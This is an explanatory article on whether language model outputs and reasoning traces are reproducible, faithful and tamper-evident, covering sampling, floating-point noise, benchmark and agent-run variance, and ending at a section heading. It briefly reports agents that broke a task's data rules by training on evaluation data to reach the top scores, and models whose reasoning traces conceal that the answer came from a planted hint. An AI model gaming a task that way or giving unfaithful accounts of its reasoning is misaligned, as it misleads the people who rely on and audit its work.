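# Reproducibility, faithfulness and tamper-resistance of language model outputs and reasoning traces

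## What it means for an output to be reproducible, faithful and tamper-evident

A language model is a computer program that continues text one small piece at a time. When asked a question, many recent models write out a passage of working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. People use the results in medicine, law and programming, mostly without being able to inspect the program itself. Three properties help them decide how much to rely on what they read. An output is reproducible if the same request produces the same output again. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A text is tamper-evident if someone can detect a change to it, whether or not anyone could have prevented the change.

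Suppose a nurse asks a model how many millilitres of syrup to give a child who weighs 18 kg, when the dose is 15 mg per kilogram and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. The model writes a short trace (18 × 15 = 270 mg; the syrup contains 24 mg per ml; 270 ÷ 24 = 11.25) and then the answer, 11.25 ml, which the nurse copies into the patient's record. She might wonder whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow, whether the arithmetic on her screen is how the model got that answer, and whether the record will still show 11.25 ml next week.

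### How a model produces text

The units a model reads and writes are tokens: short words, or fragments of longer ones. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose only three tokens are plausible at some point in the nurse's answer, with logits of 4, 3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top token's probability to 87.9%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 54.7%. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each token affects all the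 later choices, so one different token near the start can lead to a different answer.

Systems usually pick the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. Many discard the unlikely tokens first, for instance by keeping only the k most probable. The randomness comes from a number generator that produces the same sequence of draws whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Greedy decoding instead takes the highest-scoring token every time. In practice, "temperature zero" means greedy decoding, because that token's probability approaches 100% as T shrinks towards zero.

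Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* that greedy decoding would return the same text on every run if arithmetic were infinitely precise. Real processors round, and the rounding can vary with how a server organises its work. This usually doesn't change the text, but it can when the top two candidates for the next word are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny numerical shift reverses their order, and the rest of the recipe follows from the new ingredient.

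Reproducibility also depends on what counts as the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server can be deterministic, giving identical results for an identical set of requests from all its users, while any single user still sees variation because she can't control what the others send. Other inputs may be hidden from her too, such as the current date, which is often added to the system prompt (the instructions that precede a user's message) without the user's knowledge. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine models with every date of 2024 and held everything else fixed. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematical word problems. No date was reliably better than another.

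Providers have offered limited control over reproducibility. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, introduced a seed setting in 2023 and promised "mostly deterministic" outputs to customers who keep it and every other setting constant. Each response also carries a "system fingerprint", an identifier that changes when the company changes the model or the systems that run it. Microsoft, which offers the same feature, warns that outputs still vary fairly often even when the seed and fingerprint both match. A developer on OpenAI's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company has since marked the setting as deprecated, though a forum post is weak evidence. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the company's newer Claude models reject any request with a non-default temperature. Outside researchers therefore cannot run those models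 at temperature zero, which is the most common way to make an experiment repeatable.

### What counts as the same output

Two runs can agree at several levels of strictness.

| Grade | What must match | In the nurse's case |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every number the model computes, to the last binary digit | The token "11" gets exactly the same logit both times |
| Identical text | Every character | The two traces and answers read the same |
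| Same answer | The result, or the meaning | One trace multiplies first, another divides first, and both end at 11.25 ml |
| Same distribution | How often each answer appears over many runs | 11.25 ml comes up in 97 runs of 100 this week and about as often next week |
| Same benchmark score | The share of a set of test questions that the model gets right | The model gets 88% of a set of dosage questions right on both days |

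Identical bits guarantee identical text if the rule for picking tokens is also the same, but the same text can come from different bits, since logits can shift slightly without changing which token is most likely. Matching text is in turn a stricter test than matching meaning. When Thinking Machines Lab asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, the answers first diverged at his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", though the two don't contradict each other. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) measured agreement in both text and meaning over 50 runs on each of 500 question-text pairs. Exact string comparison found variation, but the outputs agreed more than 99% of the time when a second language model judged which were equivalent. That figure depends on what the judge counts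 as equivalent. Treating 11.25 ml and 11.3 ml as the same, for example, would be fine for some purposes and wrong for others.

Matching benchmark scores are the loosest grade of reproducibility in the table, because two runs can have the same score with different wording, or even with different questions wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 twice a day for seven days on each of three test sets, and the two scores from the same day always matched. They take this as a strong sign that the model is deterministic on a fixed date. It is decent evidence, but it doesn't show that the outputs were identical.

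The degree of reproducibility someone needs depends on the task. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes making only selected requests deterministic. It lists evaluation runs, safety audits and regression tests (checks that an update has not broken anything) as work that requires bit-level reproducibility, and holds that many other uses gain nothing from it. Historians who use a model to label old records can accept less. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compares a nearly reproducible model to a conscientious research assistant who would occasionally label an item differently if shown the same data many times. It also distinguishes reproducibility, which involves the same data and method, from replicability, which involves the same method and new data. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers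 who depend on commercial services archive the raw outputs, since a provider can change its systems without notice and a later re-run would then use a different system.

Researchers disagree about whether identical output is a good goal. Thinking Machines Lab treats variation at temperature zero as a bug that engineers can fix. Joshi and colleagues object that a model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that a single canonical answer leaves out the rest of it, including rare and dangerous answers that testers find only by sampling many times. This objection applies to anyone who tests a model once with greedy decoding and calls it safe. It is weaker against reproducibility itself, because a server free of numerical noise can still sample. A tester could draw a thousand varied answers from a thousand seeds and then reproduce each of them.

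### Where a reasoning trace comes from

A model will often write out its working if the user tells it to think step by step. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this behaviour can also arise through reward signals or examples of step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models are trained to do it unprompted. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate worked solutions, then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token sequences that led to correct answers more likely. Habits such as checking an intermediate result tend to become more common because they raise the success rate. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so it favours working that helps the model reach that answer,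 whether or not the working shows a reader how the model got there.

The trace is part of the computation because its tokens become input for the tokens that follow. Once the model has written "270 mg", that figure is available at the next step. But the model also does a great deal of arithmetic internally between tokens, and none of it appears as text. The nurse therefore can't tell whether the answer of 11.25 was effectively fixed before the model wrote the first line.

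Users of commercial models rarely see the raw reasoning trace. Anthropic states that no setting returns it. Customers get either an empty field, which is the default on its newer models, or a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to a model that people can run themselves and whose trace they can read, explains that OpenAI does not offer the raw trace of its hosted models either. A summary might misrepresent the trace even if the trace describes the computation accurately.

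### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They wrote before reasoning models existed and had explanations of all kinds in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was right. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and wrongly believes it shows how the program reached its prediction.

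Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore can't measure its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's decisions doesn't measure faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, but they learn nothing from them about how the system decides.

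Barez and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly, requiring that a trace also be sound reasoning, causally affect the answer, and disclose every relevant cause. If the model had written 18 × 15 = 280 and carried the error through to 11.67 ml, its trace would be an accurate record of a wrong calculation, which is faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not by Barez and colleagues'. The older, narrower definition is more useful for checking, because an auditor most needs a true account of the process when the answer is wrong.

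Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation. Explanations lose information by simplifying, so for some inputs they will diverge from what the model did. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. Assessing this still requires indirect evidence, such as whether the answer changes when the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important are deleted. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such tests are proxies with different assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Some developers aim instead for monitorability, which requires only that an observer can predict behaviour such as cheating from the trace.

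### Three points where text can change

The provider has the first opportunity to tamper, while it generates the text. It could run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, add instructions to the request or edit the output, and the result would still look normal to the nurse. The hidden date is an innocent example of such a change.

Someone can also tamper with a stored trace before it goes back to the model. In a long exchange, the customer's software often resends the earlier messages, including the trace, with each new request. Anyone who can edit that stored history could change the child's weight in the trace from 18 kg to 28 kg before the nurse asks about the next dose. Providers guard against this with encryption. Anthropic attaches an encrypted copy of the full trace to each response and verifies it when it is sent back. On some models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*,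 it also checks that the preceding messages are unchanged. The company says its aim is to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train rival models, so any protection for the nurse is a by-product. The security blog post *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* describes tests in which the provider's server returned an error for altered blocks of encrypted reasoning.

After delivery, that protection doesn't help most readers, because only the provider can read the encrypted field and the hospital's record holds only a line of plain text. A digital signature on the answer would let readers detect changes. The provider computes this code from the text with a secret key, and the code no longer matches if a single character changes. A watermark, which is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, can survive light editing, so it can indicate where a text came from but is poor evidence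 that the text is unaltered.

### Why one property does not bring the others

Suppose the nurse had also mentioned in the request that the child received 11.25 ml last month. On a well-controlled server with greedy decoding, the model would return an identical trace and answer in each of a thousand runs. But if it took the figure from that remark and then wrote arithmetic to match, every one of those traces would be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model asked for the perimeter of a triangle adopts a wrong total planted in the prompt without mentioning where it came from. A digital signature on such a misleading trace would show only that it had not been altered since it was signed.

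If the remark is removed and the model does calculate the dose by the steps it writes, the trace is faithful. At a temperature of 1, the next run may instead calculate 0.625 ml per kilogram and multiply by 18. That trace would be equally faithful, so the answer is reproducible but the text is not. In an unsigned record, an accidental or malicious edit can change 11.25 to 112.5 without leaving any sign of the change.

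The properties depend on one another when someone tries to check them. An auditor who distrusts the 112.5 could run the request again on a trusted copy of the model and compare. If the model always returns the same text, any mismatch means that something changed; otherwise, the auditor has to decide how much difference to tolerate. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for checking AI agents (models that operate software tools), defines three levels of commitment: an exact match, a minimum share of matching characters, or none. The minimum is 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose, where paraphrase is common. Outputs from different providers' models matched at 0.114 on average. The paper describes this as well below even the relaxed threshold, but 0.114 is above 0.10. On those numbers, a tolerance loose enough to accept paraphrase would also accept text from the wrong model, and it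 would certainly accept a number whose decimal point had moved one place.

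## How much outputs vary when the same request is repeated

An auditor who re-runs a request needs to know how much two honest runs usually differ before deciding how much difference to tolerate. Researchers comparing two models need to know this too, because a gap between the models' scores may come from chance variation in a single run.

### Measures of variation

Suppose the nurse's dosage question goes to the same model ten times. Seven replies are identical, two others match each other, and the tenth is worded differently and rounds the dose to 11.3 ml. Researchers use several measures to describe such results.

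| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct completions | How many different texts appear | 3 |
| Exact-match rate | The share of pairs of runs with identical text | 22 of 45 pairs, or 49% |
| Answer agreement | The share of runs that give the most common answer | 9 of 10 |
| Position of first divergence | The first token at which two runs differ | Token 14, if the first 13 are the same |
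| Standard deviation of accuracy | How far scores on a whole test scatter around their average | 1.6 points, if five runs of a test score 88, 86, 89, 87 and 90 |

A standard deviation estimated from only a few runs is imprecise. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) gives the usual approximation for its standard error, σ/√(2(N − 1)), where σ is the standard deviation and N is the number of runs. The standard error is therefore about 24% of the standard deviation with 10 runs and about 10% with 50. Many of the figures below come from 12 runs or fewer.

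### Three sources of variation

Two replies to the same request can differ because of sampling, numerical noise, or changes the provider has made to the model, its settings or its hardware without telling customers. Numerical noise consists of rounding errors, which can change which token is chosen when the top candidates have nearly equal probabilities, even under greedy decoding.

An experimenter can separate these sources by running a private copy of the model. Nobody else can change that copy, and greedy decoding removes sampling, so any remaining variation is numerical. Customers of a hosted service can't easily tell numerical noise from an unannounced change of model, even if the provider lets them set the temperature to zero. The best they can do is repeat the same test over days or weeks and look for a lasting shift. None of the studies below isolates the effect of unannounced changes,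 and several used hosted models, so their figures may partly reflect such changes.

### Greedy decoding on a fixed model

Thinking Machines Lab ran the cleanest test separating numerical noise from other causes of variation. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching exactly. The answers first diverged at token 103, where eight described Feynman's birthplace differently from the rest, so most of the 80 versions must have diverged later. With batch-invariant kernels, which keep other requests from affecting the arithmetic, all 1,000 texts were identical. Numerical noise therefore explains all the variation in this experiment, which covered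 only one prompt and one model.

A large 2024 study by Atil and colleagues, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had already found that repeated runs could produce different outputs even under nominally deterministic settings.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured what numerical noise does to test scores. They ran four open models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size: two types of Nvidia processor, two or four processors at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The prompts and the models stayed the same. These are the standard deviations across the 12 settings in BF16, a 16-bit number format that most systems use:

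| Model | Accuracy on AIME'24 (30 problems) | Accuracy on MATH500 (500 problems) | Output length on AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 119 tokens |

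The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as a variation of up to 9%, but that figure is a standard deviation, so the best and worst settings were further apart. On four processors of one type, changing only the batch size gave three scores with a standard deviation of 13.5 points, so the highest and lowest were at least 23 points apart.

The 9-point variation on AIME'24 mostly reflects how short the test is, rather than the effect of numerical noise on accuracy. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and a model with an even chance of solving each one would show a standard deviation of 9.1 points through luck alone. On MATH500, which has far more problems, the score of the model with the 9-point variation moved by about a point.

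The text was much less stable than the scores. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced at least two different outputs for 99.6% of the problems across the 12 settings, and the first difference came after 65 tokens on average. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the share of problems with any difference fell to 5.8% in the paper's detailed results, although its main text gives 2.2%. An auditor who required identical text across different hardware would have raised a false alarm on almost every problem in the 16-bit runs.

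The two reasoning models varied most, probably because they write more. Each extra token adds a chance that two almost equally likely candidates will switch rank between runs. Yuan and colleagues note that earlier work by Atil's group also found longer outputs to be less consistent. However, the set-up exaggerated the difference in length by allowing the reasoning models up to 32,768 tokens and the other two only 2,048.

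Yuan and colleagues also tried sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and averaging the scores. For the smaller of the two reasoning models, averages over 16 runs on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six settings. With 64 runs, it fell to 0.4 points. This drop is expected, but six settings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. At 64 runs, scores appeared to vary more with 32-bit arithmetic than with 16-bit (0.7 points against 0.4), which the researchers attributed to the small number of problems.

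### Why some tokens are more fragile than others

A difference in the output text shows that noise changed the choice of at least one token, but not how large the noise was. Fu and colleagues looked at the token probabilities to measure it. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times, in batches of 2 to 16 with other questions. The tests covered four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and four types of processor. They compared runs only up to the first token that differed, so that the probabilities they compared followed the same text.

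Most probabilities hardly moved. Among the ten likeliest candidates at each step, about 90% varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only around 1% varied by as much as 5%. The movement was concentrated in tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The logits behind them wobbled by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends on the gap between their logits:

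p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. If noise widens the gap by 0.05, a token at 50% moves to 51.2%, while a token at 99% moves only to 99.05%. Yuan and colleagues show a larger shift, in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and the sentence continued differently.

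The numerical noise was similar in size across all four models and all four processors, and across four sizes of one model, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, some models' outputs are less stable because they more often have near-ties between possible next tokens or write at greater length, not because their arithmetic is noisier. Fu and colleagues suggest that counting the tokens with mid-range probabilities in a single run might then be enough to predict instability, but they haven't tested this.

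They also argue that numerical noise will have a substantial effect when the temperature is above zero. That is true for someone trying to reproduce a sampled text from its seed, since a small shift in probability can change which token a given random draw selects. The argument is less convincing as a claim about the quality of answers, because moving a token's chance from 50% to 51% matters little when the program picks at random anyway.

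The two studies appear to disagree about batch size, but they varied different things, so both could be right. Fu and colleagues compared runs on a single processor, with other questions in the same batch, and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues fixed the batch size, compared different types and numbers of processors, and found more variation in smaller batches. Neither result gives a reliable rule for choosing a batch size.

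All the models in these two studies are small, and those Yuan and colleagues used are now old. Thinking Machines Lab's model is larger but dates from 2025. It is hard for outsiders to make comparable measurements on the leading commercial models, partly because some providers no longer accept a temperature of zero. Judging by the results across model sizes, the noise may be about the same size in those models, but nobody has shown this with measurements on models ranging from 12 billion parameters to the largest systems.

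### Current models at their default settings

The most recent evidence on leading models combines variation from sampling with variation from numerical noise. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) gave eight models the same 100 customer-support records and asked each model three questions, such as what the customers' top three pain points were, repeating each question ten times. They left the sampling settings at each provider's default, as most users would.

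The answers were lists of themes, so comparing strings would have exaggerated the differences. The researchers matched themes with similar names and calculated what they call theme churn:

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two answers, and M is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with two in common have a churn of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable model, with an average churn of 0.616. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.669, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.706 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.877. A manager who asked the same question twice would usually find that most of the themes had changed. When a theme appeared in both lists, the number of complaints attributed to it differed by 8% to 25% on average, depending on the model.

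The evidence that the answers change materially is good, but a figure such as "60% of the themes change" depends heavily on how similar two theme names have to be to count as a match. In a second set of runs with Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.552 under the standard rule, 0.357 under the loosest rule tested and 0.812 under the strictest. The study also has no human baseline. Two analysts asked to name three pain points might disagree too, especially if several complaints were about equally common.

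With more data, Claude Fable 5's churn rose to 0.623 at 1,000 records and 0.726 at 5,000, although the second figure is based on only nine usable answers. Splitting 1,000 records among ten parallel calls and merging the results gave Claude Opus 4.8 a churn of 0.841, compared with 0.765 for a single call.

A system that looked up stored categories was much more consistent. With the same model and the same 1,000 records, its churn was 0.104, and the counts for matching themes never changed. The system had assigned the records to categories before anyone asked a question, so the model had far less to decide. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the categories could bring the instability back, and that a stable answer can still be wrong. Outsiders also can't check the production system or the private data used in the comparison.

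### Agents

An agent works inside a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model run commands and read the results over many steps. Each result becomes part of the text the model continues, so one different token early in a run can lead to a different command, a different result and eventually a different outcome.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much the share of problems an agent solves varies between repeated runs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. They ran every combination of three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of each of these 12 configurations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7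 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Setting the temperature to zero, rather than to the model developer's recommended value, did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores in any of the six pairs, and slightly increased it in some. With ten runs per configuration, these increases are too small to show that a temperature of zero makes scores more variable. The results do suggest that numerical noise, together with any variation in the tools, is enough to produce nearly the full spread, because once two runs differ by a token, they behave much like two separate attempts.

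The records of the attempts support this explanation. For a model called DeepSWE-preview on the simpler scaffold, runs first diverged at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. Both are very early in an attempt that includes many commands and their results. In one example with greedy decoding, two runs of Qwen3-32B on a problem in the web framework Django matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in one file and put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

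Greedy decoding also lowered the scores of some models. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems on the simpler scaffold at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature zero. On the other scaffold, it fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Testing this model at temperature zero would have badly underestimated it without making its score repeatable. A larger model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both temperatures, but it scored 63.5% on one scaffold and 34.9% on the other.

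Individual tasks can vary much more than whole benchmarks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started from an identical state each time. The paper presents this case to illustrate the problem, so it is probably an extreme one. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports low variance between runs on only 16 coding scenarios. Its overall score averages graded reviews and formal checks from 32 sessions, so good and bad sessions can cancel out and leave the average stable.

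For a team with one job to do, the spread of results on a single task may be more relevant than a benchmark average. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 runs on one task, in which an agent had to improve a program that predicts late flights. The score was AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

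The main experiment combined three agent programs with two recent open models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. After excluding runs that broke the task's data rules, the researchers found a median standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing, while the six pairings' averages differed by at most 0.0095. In comparisons of two pairings on the same model, using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible selections of runs.

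The gap between the best and worst pairings was real, since an average over 52 runs has a standard error of about 0.0015, but a single run, or even three, can't reveal it reliably. Similarly, switching to a larger model raised the average by 0.0091, yet the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between one run of each.

Scoring and retraining contributed very little to the spread. Rerunning a finished program changed its AUC by about 0.0002 in the cases that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked, so the variation came from what the agents wrote. Some of it could still reflect changes at the hosted services, whose software and hardware the researchers didn't control. They found no sign of drift in the larger model's runs, where the first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places. That argues against a lasting change during those two days, but the check could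 have missed a temporary one.

The study covers a single task, and the exact figures may not hold even for similar data. When the researchers tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the typical standard deviation within a pairing fell to 0.0060 and the span between pairings fell to 0.0021. Results still varied more between runs of the same pairing than between pairings.

### At least one success, or success every time

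An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks each time or different ones. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs with GPT-4, now a very old model, on a smaller version of SWE-bench. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the problems, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points. But 32.7% of the problems were solved in at least one run, so the runs solved partly different problems.

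Two measures make this visible. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is called pass^k. If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, researchers estimate them as follows and then average over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Suppose an agent solves a task in seven of ten attempts. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three of the attempts. All but one include a success, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. All three attempts succeed in C(7, 3) = 35 of the choices, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. For a single attempt, both measures equal the success rate of 70%.

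Bjarnason and colleagues found large gaps between pass@5 and pass^5. DeepSWE-preview on the second scaffold had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. An agent that always solved the same 34.4% of tasks and never solved the others would score 34.4% on both measures, while one with a 34.4% chance on every task would have a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. DeepSWE-preview falls between these extremes because it nearly always solves some tasks, never solves others and solves many only on some attempts. Devstral-2 on the simpler scaffold was more consistent relative to its success rate of 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

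The relevant measure depends on how the attempts are used. The nurse uses every answer, so she needs the model to be right every time, which is what pass^k measures. A programmer who can test five proposed fixes needs only one that works, so pass@k is the relevant measure. A high pass@k is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured the gain from such a selection on their flight task. Keeping the best of three attempts, judged on data that the agents could also see, raised the median AUC on hidden data by 0.0081, and keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. A few repeats were enough to get a better program, even though they weren't enough to determine which agent was better. On the next year's flights, the gain from three attempts shrank to 0.0022.

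Selecting runs by score alone is also risky. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the data rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Anyone who kept the top-scoring run would probably have picked one that broke the rules. The researchers recommend checking every attempt first and ranking only those that pass.

### How many runs a comparison needs

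The spread between runs determines how many are needed to tell two agents apart. Suppose each agent makes n runs, and single runs scatter with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To detect a true difference δ in 80% of experiments, δ has to be a further 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. This gives δ = 2.80 × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

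n ≈ 15.7 (σ/δ)²

for each agent. With the flight study's σ of 0.0107, the formula gives these numbers:

| True difference in AUC | Runs needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 0.0245 | 3 |
| 0.0107 (one standard deviation) | 16 |
| 0.0095 (widest gap between any two pairings) | 20 |
| 0.0053 (widest gap between two agent programs on one model) | 64 |
| 0.0020 | 450 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Three runs per agent, which is common in practice, would reliably detect only a difference more than twice as large as any between the six pairings. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka round the constant up to 16, so their numbers are slightly higher, such as about 66 runs where the table has 64. They take their approximations from Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which covers error bars, paired comparisons and sample-size planning for tests of language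 models.

The formula needs a value for σ before the experiment starts, usually from a pilot or an earlier study. It also assumes that both agents vary by the same amount and that their averages follow a normal distribution, which makes it less reliable when it calls for only two or three runs. The gaps in the table are the widest that the researchers saw, and a gap chosen after seeing the results tends to overstate the true difference. A team planning its own test would do better to use the smallest difference that would change its decision.

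The same calculation applies to benchmark scores. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. If each agent is run only once, two identical agents would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. Many claimed improvements on this kind of benchmark are about that size, so a single pair of scores is poor evidence for them. One run of each agent may be enough to detect a 10-point gap.

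Repeating the same tasks reduces only part of the uncertainty in a score, because the choice of tasks also involves luck. If the 500 problems behind DeepSWE-preview's 34.4% score are treated as a random sample of similar problems, a single run's score has a standard error of √(0.344 × 0.656 / 500), or 2.1 points. Variation between runs and the choice of problems each contribute 1.5 points, and the two combine as squares. Averaging ten runs cuts the first contribution to 0.5 points and the total to 1.6, but only adding problems can bring the total below 1.5. The choice of problems adds less uncertainty to a comparison between two agents if both attempt the same problems and the analysis compares them problem by problem, because a problem that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

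## Why identical requests give different outputs, and what it costs to prevent it

Numerical noise comes from rounding, but rounding alone would produce the same answer every time. The noise varies between identical requests because of how servers share processors among users, and most remedies try to keep that sharing from affecting the output.

### From rounding to a different word

Computers store most of the numbers in a model in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of every addition. The total can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

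Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and a token's logit is the sum of eight numbers: 10.0 and seven copies of 0.04. The exact total is 10.28. If the computer starts with 10.0 and adds the others one at a time, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the numbers in two groups of four, the first group comes to 10.0 and the second to 0.16. Together they make 10.16, which rounds to 10.2.

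Real formats behave the same way. The 16-bit BF16 format keeps about two to three decimal digits, and 32-bit numbers keep about seven. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 add up to 1.0078 in BF16 if the two small numbers are added first, but to 1.0 if the large one comes second. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result. Many programs keep their running totals in 32 bits and round to 16 only at the end, so the errors in a working model are usually much smaller than those in the three-digit example. But each token takes an enormous number of sums, and later sums use the results of earlier ones.

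A kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a processor, determines the order of addition. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have a hundred or more cores working at once, and a kernel is fast only if it keeps them all busy. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a two-core GPU. With a batch of four requests, each core can take complete sums and add them from left to right. With only one request, one core would sit idle, so the kernel gives each core half of the sum and then combines the two results.

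The logit in the example would then be 10.2 when the nurse's request runs alone and 10.0 when it runs with three others. If another token's logit is 10.1 both times, greedy decoding picks a different token in each case.

Servers add new requests to the batch and remove finished ones between tokens, so the batch size can change many times during a single answer, depending on how many other people are using the service.

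Most of these changes have no visible effect. *LLM-42* reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 350 requests with answers of 512 tokens. The researchers ran the requests one at a time, then again with six arriving every second. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched in full. After the first difference, however, most matched for almost no tokens before differing again. Reasoning models are exposed to this because they write more and because, as Yuan and colleagues found, their two most likely tokens are often nearly tied.

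### Why random thread order is mostly not the cause

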